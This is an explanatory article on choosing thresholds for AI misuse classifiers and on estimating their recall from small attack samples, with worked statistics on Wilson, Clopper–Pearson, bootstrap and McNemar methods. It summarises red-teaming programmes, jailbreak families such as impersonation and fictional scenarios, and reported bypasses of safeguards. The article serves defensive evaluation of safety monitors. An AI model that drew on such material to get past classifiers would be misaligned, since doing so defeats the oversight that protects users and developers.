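# Setting safety classifier thresholds from tiny samples of adversarial inputs

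## Scores, thresholds and the shortage of attack examples

A misuse detector is a program that monitors the inputs to an AI system for attempts to get harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers run these detectors because training a model to refuse does not stop every determined user. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The detector gives each input a score, and a higher score means that misuse is more likely. Developers must then choose a threshold, and the system flags any input that scores at or above it. The threshold determines how many attacks the system catches and how many harmless users it disturbs. Developers often have thousands of harmless inputs to base this choice on, but only a few dozen attacks.

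### From an input to a decision

Detectors compute their scores in different ways. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for Google's Gemini models. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. The probe reduces the activations to a single number $z$, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts $z$ to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system can intervene before the model answers.

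*Constitutional Classifiers* describes an output detector that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The detector is a fine-tuned language model that scores an answer token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once any token's score passes the threshold. For statistical purposes, each answer still has one score, the highest that any of its tokens reaches, because that score alone determines whether the detector flags the answer.

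Scores between 0 and 1 need not be probabilities, because only their order affects the classifier's decisions. If a developer squared every score and the threshold, each decision would stay the same.

Three rates describe a detector at a given threshold. Recall, which many papers call the detection rate or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The miss rate is one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate but never reduces either.

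Suppose a developer has 2,000 benign prompts and 40 attacks. Setting the threshold at the 20th-highest benign score makes the detector flag 20 of the benign prompts, a false positive rate of 1%. At that threshold it also flags 38 of the 40 attacks, a measured recall of 95%. The attacks come from five attack families, which are groups of attacks made with the same technique or template, and each family has eight prompts. Attacks in the same family tend to get similar scores. Both misses are in one family, so the detector catches six of the eight attacks in that family and all 32 in the other four.

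### Why false positive rates have to be low

None of these rates depends on how common attacks are. Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, and there are few even in data from places where one would expect them. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) pooled several public collections of chatbot conversations, including some from jailbreaking communities. Manual inspection of a sample showed that most of the conversations were general-knowledge questions or tests of what the system could do.

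Say that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and that a service receives a million prompts a day. A detector with 95% recall catches 95 of the 100 attacks. At a false positive rate of 1% it also flags 9,999 harmless prompts, about 105 for every attack it catches. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, the share of flags that point to a real attack is

$$\frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

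| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

The table is generous to its lower rows, because it holds recall at 95% while a stricter threshold would normally catch fewer attacks.

Network security researchers faced this problem long before chatbot developers did. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. A lecture in UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* works through a much milder case, in which 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector correctly classifies 90% of attacks and 90% of harmless connections. Even then, about 92% of its alarms are false.

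How low the false positive rate must be depends on what a flag does. If a flag triggers a refusal, every false positive turns a legitimate user away. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which they called impractically high. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% for the successor system over a month of live traffic.

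Developers can tolerate more false positives when a flag merely sends the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a deliberately wide "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that the fallback triggered in under 5% of sessions. This was still enough of a problem that Anthropic retrained a classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

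A 1% false positive rate per prompt, though, gives a harmless session of 20 prompts an 18% chance of at least one flag, if flags are independent. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) uses 1% as its deployment-oriented setting and keeps 5% mainly for comparison with earlier research. For a detector that refuses requests on a large service, 1% is closer to the highest acceptable rate than to a good target.

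### Two ways to fix the threshold

The developer in the example used a benign-set threshold: a false-alarm budget and the benign scores determined it, and the attacks played no part. Tehabsim and colleagues write this as

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the budget, $s(x)$ is the score of prompt $x$, $C$ is a set of benign prompts and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value with a share $1-\alpha$ of their scores below it. Here $C$ is the calibration set, the examples that a developer uses to choose the threshold. A test set consists of separate examples that serve only to measure the detector afterwards. In the running example the 2,000 benign prompts are the calibration set and the 40 attacks are the test set. The 1% therefore describes the calibration prompts themselves, and checking it would take fresh benign ones.

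To set a threshold from the attack set, the developer chooses a target recall, sorts the attack scores, places the threshold low enough to catch the desired share, and accepts whatever false positive rate results. For a 95% target and 40 attacks, the threshold is the third-lowest attack score, so it depends on the few lowest-scoring attacks in the sample. Catching all 40 would require lowering the threshold to the lowest attack score. If that attack scored no higher than the median benign prompt, the detector would flag half of all harmless traffic. Benign data are plentiful enough to measure the false positive rate precisely. Recall is harder to check, because the calibration attacks meet the target by construction and only new attacks can test it.

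Cunningham and colleagues used both methods in one system. Their second-stage classifier can refuse a request, so they set it to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The first stage, which uses less computation, just passes suspicious exchanges to the second, so a false alarm there only wastes some processing. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. This sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

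Some procedures use both benign examples and attacks. Sharma and colleagues looked for the pair of thresholds, one for prompts and one for answers, that gave the highest recall on a set of jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Many pairs satisfied the limits, so the attacks helped determine the choice. With a single threshold, the benign set alone would have determined it, because the lowest threshold within the limits always catches the most attacks. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error in which the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the miss rate.

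Once attacks influence the threshold in this way, recall measured on those same attacks tends to be too high. Kramár and colleagues guarded against this by testing on prompts of a different kind from those they had tuned on. Cunningham and colleagues, however, averaged the scores of two detectors using the weights that did best on the test set. Equal weights did nearly as well, so the effect was probably small.

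### Why attacks are scarce

Running a service generates benign prompts as a by-product, but good attacks take skilled labour. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their prototype and estimated that 183 actively took part, spending roughly 4,700 hours in total. The programme paid out $95,000 and received 113 reports. No reported attack got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems. Red-teamers sent these systems about 1.7 million queries in total and found 21 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

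Those 21 could not serve as a test set for recall, because each had already beaten the detector. A fair sample consists of attacks that would work on the model without its detector, whether or not the detector stops them. Such attacks are easier to find, but most attempts still fail. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the attacks from a red-teaming challenge into seven families, with success rates ranging from 9.4% to 17.2% by family. At those rates, collecting 40 working attacks takes about 230 to 430 attempts. A varied sample is even harder to get, because one family, impersonation and fictional scenarios, appeared in 51% of the dialogues.

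Much larger attack sets exist, but their size can mislead. Kramár and colleagues built one by applying a list of known jailbreaks to every harmful prompt in an evaluation set. The number of examples is therefore the number of techniques times the number of requests, and it grows with each added request even if nobody has found a new technique. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that the prompts published for one attack family all shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in a string of characters at the end. They evaluated 500 of these near-copies, which carry far less information than 500 separate attacks would. Some other families in the same collection had only 19, 37 or 44 prompts.

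A new attack technique may first appear as a single report. In June 2026, Amazon researchers described a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms on routine coding work. Because the classifier was trained to stop this technique, the 99% figure doesn't estimate its recall on the next one.

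### What counts as an attack

An attack set can contain every prompt that uses a jailbreak technique or only those that produced harmful answers, and the two definitions can give very different samples. Sharma and colleagues found that a version of their model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of a sample of red-teamers' prompts, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to evade the classifiers. For a later evaluation, they removed prompts that did not get harmful answers from such a model. Kramár and colleagues likewise checked that their rewritten attacks still led to harmful responses, since rewriting can make a malicious prompt innocent. Tehabsim and colleagues used the broader definition and interpreted their recall figures as detection of attack prompts. They did so after an audit found that only 3 of 40 answers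 an automated judge had marked harmful met a stricter standard of usable harm.

The narrower definition is closer to what a developer wants to prevent, but it shrinks an already small sample and adds a judgement about harm that can be wrong. It can also be unclear which requests count as benign. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign, and its classifiers deliberately block many of the low-risk dual-use ones. A developer who counts those requests as benign will measure a higher false positive rate for the same detector. In the running example, the model answered all 40 attacks harmfully when no detector was in place, and the benign prompts are ordinary user requests.

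### Three sources of error

The developer's 95% could be wrong because of which attacks happened to be in the sample. Even with a fixed threshold and attacks drawn independently from a stable population, a sample of 40 would leave the true recall uncertain. A detector with a true recall of 90% would catch at least 38 of 40 attacks about 22% of the time, and one with a true recall of 85% would do so about 5% of the time.

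Chance also affects the threshold itself. Another 2,000 benign prompts from the same traffic would have a different 20th-highest score, and the true false positive rate at the developer's threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5%. The effect on recall depends on how many attacks score close to the threshold, and it can be large. For one family and detector, Tehabsim and colleagues saw recall rise from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. The problem is worse when the threshold is set from the attack examples, because it then depends on a handful of low-scoring attacks.

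The remaining error comes from which attack families the developer sampled. The detector missed no prompts in four of the five families and two of eight in the other. Had a second family been as weak as that one, the detector would have caught 36 of 40, or 90%. Recall also depends on how often attackers use each family, and they do not use them all equally. If half of all real attacks used the weak family, and the measured rates held, recall would be 87.5%. Collecting hundreds more prompts from the same five families would give more precise rates for those families, but it would not show how well the detector handles a sixth. Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge that their own error bars cover the families they observed and leave out jailbreak strategies they had not seen.

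## Confidence intervals for recall at a fixed threshold

The 40 attacks stand in for a much larger population: all the prompts that attackers might write with the same techniques. Nobody knows the detector's recall on that population, and a confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for it. The attacks played no part in setting the threshold, so they can serve as a fair test. The simplest analysis treats each attack as an independent trial that the detector catches with probability $p$, the true recall. The number caught, $X$, out of $n$ attacks then follows a binomial distribution:

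$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Independence is an optimistic assumption for attacks that come in families, and the real uncertainty is larger.

### The normal interval

The measured recall is $\hat{p} = X/n$. A single trial has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $n$ independent trials has variance $p(1-p)/n$. By the central limit theorem, that average is approximately normally distributed when $n$ is large, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Since $p$ is unknown, the textbook formula puts the measured recall in its place:

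$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Statisticians call this the normal or Wald interval. For 38 of 40 it is $0.95 \pm 0.068$, or 88.2% to 101.8%. Recall can't exceed 100%, and capping the interval there wouldn't change the lower end, which matters more for safety. If the detector had caught all 40 attacks, $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, even though 40 attacks can't prove that a detector is perfect.

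Both problems come from estimating the spread from a sample that contains few misses or none. A detector with a true recall of 95% has a 12.9% chance of catching all 40 attacks, and the interval then excludes the true value. The interval also excludes it in the rare samples with seven or more misses, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true recall only 86.8% of the time. This percentage is called the interval's coverage.

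More data does not reliably fix this. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001), Brown, Cai and DasGupta showed that the normal interval's exact coverage rises and falls as the sample grows. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The same holds for a recall of 99.5%, since the formula treats catches and misses alike. Many textbooks allow the formula if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five. The running example, with two misses, would probably fail that test, but Brown and colleagues showed that coverage can be as low as 87.5% even in very large samples that pass it.

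### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval uses the same normal approximation but does not substitute $\hat{p}$ for $p$ in the standard deviation. It keeps every value of $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{X + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

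If the classifier catches 38 of 40 adversarial inputs, the 95% Wilson interval for recall is 83.5% to 98.6%. Its centre is 91.1%, below the observed recall of 95%, because the formula in effect adds about 1.9 catches and 1.9 misses to the data. This pulls the centre towards 50%, strongly in a small sample and less as $n$ grows.

The Clopper–Pearson interval does without the normal approximation and works from the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the recall at which catching $X$ or more attacks would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper limit $p_U$ is the recall at which catching $X$ or fewer would be equally unlikely:

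$$P(K \ge X \mid p = p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(K \le X \mid p = p_U) = 0.025$$

Here $K$ is the number of attacks out of $n$ that a detector with the given recall would catch, and the binomial formula supplies both probabilities. For 38 of 40 the solutions are 83.1% and 99.4%. Nobody has to solve these equations by hand, because the limits are also quantiles of the Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. If $B(q; a, b)$ is the value below which a share $q$ of the Beta$(a,b)$ distribution lies, then

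$$p_L = B(0.025;\, X,\, n-X+1), \qquad p_U = B(0.975;\, X+1,\, n-X)$$

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution describing the developer's beliefs about recall before seeing the test results. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every recall from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $X$ catches and $n-X$ misses, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta$(X+1, n-X+1)$. In the example this is Beta(39, 3), and its middle 95% runs from 83.5% to 98.5%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives more weight to very high and very low recalls and moves the interval up slightly, to about 85–99%.

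The Bayesian and Clopper–Pearson formulas are closely related, as Thulin showed in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). When a classifier catches 38 of 40 inputs, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit equals the uniform-prior lower limit for 37 of 39, the same sample with one catch removed. The upper limit equals the uniform-prior upper limit for 38 of 39, the original sample with one miss removed.

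| Interval | 38 of 40 caught | 40 of 40 caught | Coverage if true recall is 95% and n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.2% to 101.8% | 100% to 100% | 86.8% |
| Wilson | 83.5% to 98.6% | 91.2% to 100% | 95.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83.1% to 99.4% | 91.2% to 100% | 98.6% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 83.5% to 98.5% | 91.4% to 99.9% | 95.2% |

### When the choice matters

Clopper–Pearson's coverage is at least 95% whatever the true recall is. This guarantee makes the interval wider, by about $1/n$ on average in reasonably large samples, according to Thulin. Brown and colleagues considered the method "wastefully conservative" unless someone strictly needs the guarantee, and recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. Thulin was more sympathetic, partly because some regulators require exact intervals and partly because one can often be sure that the data are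 binomial. The second argument is weak for attack sets because Clopper–Pearson guarantees its coverage only for independent trials, and attacks built from shared templates are not independent.

The Wilson interval's coverage averages close to 95% across possible recalls, but it is lower for some of them, especially near 100%. Suppose the true recall is 99.6% and the detector is tested on 40 adversarial inputs. A single miss puts the interval's upper end just below 99.6%, so the interval contains the true recall only when the detector catches all 40, which happens 85% of the time. Otherwise, the interval underestimates an excellent detector's recall, which is the safer error for a misuse monitor.

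Given the uniform prior and the data, the Beta posterior puts a 95% probability on recall lying between 83.5% and 98.5%. A confidence interval does not support that statement, because its 95% describes how the method performs over repeated samples. However, the Bayesian statement depends on the prior being reasonable, and a uniform prior gives a 50% probability to recall below 50%, which few developers would believe of a detector they are about to deploy.

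With 38 of 40 inputs detected, the normal interval's lower limit is about five percentage points above the other three in the table, which differ from one another by at most half a point. If a company's policy required a lower limit of at least 85%, the detector would pass with the normal interval and fail with any of the other three.

The choice matters more for a one-sided limit, which lets a developer state that recall is at least some value and puts the whole 5% risk of error on that side. For 38 of 40 attacks caught, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is 85.1%. Thulin left the one-sided Wilson limit out of the comparison because it performs very poorly. If a detector catches all 40 attacks, the Wilson limit is 93.7%. But a detector with a true recall of 93.5% would catch all 40 in 6.8% of samples, so the limit would be too high more often than the permitted 5%.

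### When the detector misses nothing

If the detector catches every attack, the exact one-sided limit has a simple formula. A detector with recall $p$ catches all $n$ attacks with probability $p^n$. The 95% lower limit is the recall at which this would happen just 5% of the time:

$$p_L^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_L = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a classifier catches all 30 attacks in a sample, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its recall is therefore 90.5%. If it catches all 50 in a sample of 50, the limit is 94.2%. A two-sided interval uses 0.025 in place of 0.05, which lowers the limit for 40 attacks from 92.8% to 91.2%. Developers should decide which version to use before they see the results.

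The rule of three is a common shortcut. If a classifier misses none of $n$ attacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 40 attacks, the rule gives a bound of 7.5%, slightly above the exact 7.2%.

The lower limit approaches 100% slowly as the number of attacks grows. To claim a recall of at least 95%, a developer needs 59 attacks without a miss. A claim of at least 99% requires 299, and a claim of at least 99.9% requires 2,995. For each of the four families in which the detector caught all eight attacks, the lower limit is only 68.8%.

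*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to safety benchmarks, counting harmful outputs instead of missed attacks. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, its true rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But a model that produces a harmful output once in every 1,000 prompts would have a 73.1% chance of producing none on the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT. A perfect score is worth reporting with its bound, because a detector or model with a serious weakness could also achieve one.

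### How many attacks a given precision takes

The table gives the Clopper–Pearson interval for a measured recall of 95% at several sample sizes, and the one-sided lower limit for a measured recall of 100%.

| Attacks | 95% interval for a measured recall of 95% | Width in percentage points | One-sided lower limit with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.1% to 99.9% | 24.7 | 86.1% |
| 40 | 83.1% to 99.4% | 16.3 | 92.8% |
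| 100 | 88.7% to 98.4% | 9.6 | 97.0% |
| 200 | 91.0% to 97.6% | 6.6 | 98.5% |
| 400 | 92.4% to 96.9% | 4.5 | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% to 96.3% | 2.8 | 99.7% |

Going from 100 attacks to 400 roughly halves the width, because the standard deviation of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Most of each interval lies below 95%, particularly in the upper rows. When measured recall is 95% on a small sample, the true recall could therefore be further below 95% than above it.

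Developers can use such figures to plan a test. Thulin calculated that a Clopper–Pearson interval requires 329 trials to average five points wide when the true rate is 5% or 95%. The Jeffreys interval requires about 40 fewer. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, did similar calculations for researchers who classify text, using the Agresti–Coull interval, a simplified relative of Wilson's. For a margin of five points on either side at 95% confidence, they need 93 positive examples if the classifier's recall is 95%, and 145 if it is 90%. A developer who plans for 95% recall will therefore have too few attacks if the detector turns out to be weaker. The developer's 2,000 benign prompts don't narrow the interval, because recall is measured only on positive examples.

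### Simulations with small test sets

Each exact calculation above shows how an interval behaves at one true recall. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) covered a wide range of true success rates by simulating tests of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the normal interval relies.) For their experiment on independent questions, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in total. They then built intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The results barely changed across five runs with different random seeds.

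In small samples, the normal interval and the bootstrap interval, which comes from resampling the test data many times, both covered the true rate much less often than stated. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level at all four sizes. Clopper–Pearson intervals covered the true rate more often than the stated level required, which made them wider. The normal and bootstrap intervals were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved.

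The design favoured the Bayesian interval because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumed as its prior, which guaranteed correct average coverage. The Wilson interval had no such advantage, so its good result is more informative. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of true rates, including one concentrated at high success rates. There the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem shrank fairly quickly as sample size grew. Fixing the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95% gave results similar to those from these other distributions.

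For a good detector, the 92.5% figure overstates the normal interval's coverage, because it averages over all success rates and coverage is lowest when the rate is near 0% or 100%. With 100 attacks and a true recall of 95%, the binomial formula gives the normal interval a coverage of 87.7%. Anglin simulated recalls of up to 95% and found that the normal interval's coverage was often below 90%, and sometimes 60% or less, when recall was high and there were fewer than 50 examples. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) had already reported a similar gap for samples of 20, with mean coverage of 85.1% for the normal interval and 95.3% for Wilson's.

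Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson for a single pass rate measured on 15 to 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Since the simulations agree so closely, a developer with 40 attacks has no good reason to use the normal interval. Wilson is a sensible default for a two-sided range, and Clopper–Pearson is better for a one-sided claim about minimum recall.

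### Comparing two detectors on the same attacks

Suppose the developer tests a second detector, with its own threshold also set to flag 1% of the benign prompts, and it catches 34 of the same 40 attacks, for a measured recall of 85%, ten points below the first detector's. The separate Clopper–Pearson intervals, 83% to 99% and 70% to 94%, overlap widely, but they don't account for both detectors being tested on the same attacks. An attack that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other, and comparing the detectors attack by attack removes the effect of this shared difficulty. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, for 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard, a paired analysis needed fewer items than the standard unpaired formula in every case, by a median factor of 2.15.

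Attacks that both detectors catch, or both miss, say nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the number that only the first detector catches and $c$ the number that only the second catches. The difference in measured recall is $(b-c)/n$. If the two detectors have equal recall, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one:

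$$p\text{-value} = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

(If the split is even, the p-value is 1.) By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real difference.

If the second detector misses the same two attacks as the first and four more, the disagreements split 4–0 and the p-value is 0.125. If it catches those two but misses six others, the split is 6–2 and the p-value is 0.29. The gap in recall is ten points in both cases, and the developer cannot rule out luck in either.

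A 5–0 split gives a p-value of 0.063, so if all the disagreements go the same way, there must be at least six to get below 0.05. With one disagreement the other way, the split must be at least 8–1. A worked example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has this split, with a p-value of 0.039. With two the other way, the split must be at least 10–2. On 40 attacks, splits of 6–0, 8–1 and 10–2 correspond to gaps in recall of 15, 17.5 and 20 percentage points.

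The first detector missed only two attacks, so a second detector that caught every attack would do better on two and worse on none, which gives a p-value of 0.5. No detector could therefore show a statistically significant improvement over the first on this test set.

The problem is worse within a single family. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared how well AI models and people noticed flaws deliberately added to audio clips, with at most eight clips per comparison. Seven of the 48 comparisons were significant under an unpaired method, but only two were significant under McNemar's paired test, and both were 8–0 splits.

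A test can also miss a real difference because the sample is small. Suppose the true recalls are 95% and 85%, and the weaker detector never catches an attack that the stronger one misses. This is the best case for the test, because every disagreement favours the stronger detector. Even so, 40 attacks would yield the required six disagreements only 21% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take 78 attacks.

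For larger samples, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an approximation to the smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time:

$$2.80\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the share of items on which the two systems disagree. In its own example, 35 disagreements on 200 questions allow a test to detect a difference of 8.3 points. With 40 attacks and disagreement on 20% of them, the result is 19.8 points, so practically all eight disagreements would have to favour the same detector. With 400 attacks and 10% disagreement it is 4.4 points. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of AI agents with 45 paired scenarios, includes a table of such limits for each possible number of disagreements, which helps readers tell a small difference from an uninformative test.

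An interval for the difference is more useful than a p-value alone, because it includes the sizes of gap that the data still allow. Bowyer and colleagues recommended a Bayesian method for paired data after the alternatives they tried performed badly in small samples. Arawjo later tested an interval they had not included, by Bonett and Price, and found that it had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method and ran much faster. It adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction, so that $\tilde{b} = (b+1)/(n+2)$ and $\tilde{c} = (c+1)/(n+2)$, and then calculates

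$$\tilde{b} - \tilde{c} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{b}+\tilde{c}-(\tilde{b}-\tilde{c})^2}{n+2}}$$

The first detector's advantage could be anywhere from −1.5 to 20.6 percentage points for the 4–0 split, and from −5 to 24 points for the 6–2 split. A developer would have some reason to prefer the first detector, but could not rule out that the second is slightly better.

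## Bootstrap intervals and bias when the threshold is estimated

The intervals above treat the developer's threshold as fixed, which is enough for a claim about that threshold. "95% recall at a 1% false positive rate" is a stronger claim because it refers to the threshold that would flag exactly 1% of all benign traffic. That threshold is unknown, and the 20th-highest of 2,000 benign scores is only an estimate of it.

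If the benign scores are independent draws from one population and no two are equal, the error in that estimate has a simple distribution. For a threshold at the $r$-th highest of $n$ benign scores,

$$\text{true false positive rate} \sim \text{Beta}(r,\; n+1-r)$$

*FARE* (2026), a paper on catching "bait-and-switch" image generators, derives this result by replacing each score with the share of benign traffic that scores higher. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 however the scores are distributed, and the $r$-th smallest of $n$ such shares has this Beta distribution. With $r = 20$ and $n = 2{,}000$, the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 0.61% to 1.48%, which gives the earlier range of about 0.6% to 1.5%.

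The relative error depends mainly on $r$, the number of benign prompts that the threshold flags. In *FARE*, a target false positive rate of 0.1% with 10,000 benign scores leaves ten above the threshold, and the true rate could be between 0.048% and 0.171%. The formula doesn't give the effect on recall, but the bootstrap can estimate it from the data.

### How the bootstrap works

The best way to find out how much measured recall varies would be to collect many new sets of 40 attacks and measure recall on each. The bootstrap imitates this with the one set available. It draws 40 attacks at random from that set, putting each one back before the next draw, so some attacks appear more than once and about a third don't appear at all. It then calculates recall on this resample and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates how much recall would vary across new sets.

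The simplest interval, the percentile bootstrap, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled recalls. With the threshold fixed, the number of attacks caught in a resample follows a binomial distribution, with a success rate of 95% in the running example, so the interval can be calculated without simulation. Both misses are absent from 12.9% of resamples, which therefore have a recall of 100%. The interval is 87.5% to 100%.

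The percentile interval's lower end is four points above the Wilson interval's 83.5%, and at this sample size the method's intervals generally miss the true recall too often. If the true recall is 95%, the percentile interval from 40 attacks contains it only about 87% of the time, no better than the normal interval. Bowyer and colleagues saw the same weakness in simulations, even with 10,000 resamples per interval, because more resampling can't add information missing from the sample. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals remain better for recall at a fixed threshold, but the bootstrap also works for quantities that have no simple formula, such as recall at an estimated threshold.

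Two common variants treat the resampled recalls differently. The basic bootstrap reflects their percentiles around the measured recall. For 38 of 40, or 95%, this gives a lower limit of $2 \times 95 - 100 = 90\%$ and an upper limit of $2 \times 95 - 87.5 = 102.5\%$. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, uses percentiles of the resampled recalls other than the 2.5th and 97.5th, to correct for bias and for a spread that changes with the true recall.

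André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared all three on simulated data based on the results of 19 models on each of 24 medical imaging tasks. The basic bootstrap usually had the worst coverage. BCa did well in many settings but failed badly for the median. It may also fail for detector thresholds, because a threshold, like a median, is a quantile.

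The number of resamples matters less. André and colleagues mostly used 9,999, the default in a popular Python library. *pROC*, a paper that introduced a software package for evaluating diagnostic tests, advises using 2,000 resamples to estimate the first significant digit of an interval's endpoints and 10,000 to estimate the second.

### Resampling the benign prompts too

To include the threshold's error, the developer resamples both sets and sets the threshold afresh each time:

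1. Draw 2,000 benign scores at random from the 2,000, with replacement.
2. Make the 20th-highest of the drawn scores the threshold.
3. Draw 40 attack scores from the 40, with replacement.
4. Calculate the share of these attacks that score at or above the new threshold.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

Resampling only the attacks skips the first two steps and uses the original threshold throughout. In the full procedure, the threshold varies between resamples. For example, if the 15 highest-scoring benign prompts are drawn at least 20 times in total, the new threshold is at or above the 15th-highest original score. The middle 95% of resampled thresholds fall between the 13th- and 30th-highest original scores, which flag 0.65% and 1.5% of the benign prompts. This range closely matches the one from the Beta formula.

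Suppose the two missed attacks score far below the threshold, while three of the 38 caught attacks score just above it, between the 15th- and 16th-highest benign scores. The detector misses those three whenever the resampled threshold reaches the 15th-highest score, which happens in about 12% of resamples. Resampling both the benign scores and the attacks gives a percentile interval of 82.5% to 100%, compared with 87.5% to 100% from resampling the attacks alone. If no attack scored near the threshold, the two intervals would be the same.

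The right interval depends on the claim. If the developer freezes the threshold and deploys it, recall at that threshold is a fixed quantity, and the only uncertainty comes from the sample of attacks. Error in the threshold then affects the false positive rate, which the developer can report separately with its own interval. If the claim is about recall at an actual false positive rate of 1%, for instance to compare detectors at the same rate, the interval has to include error from both the threshold and the sample of attacks.

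An example in *pROC* shows that the choice can matter. For a clinical grading scale, the interval for sensitivity (the medical term for recall) was 26.0% to 54.0% at one threshold. At a fixed specificity of 90% (a false positive rate of 10%), it was 32.8% to 68.8%. The second interval is eight points wider, but part of the difference may arise because specificity at the first threshold was probably above 90%.

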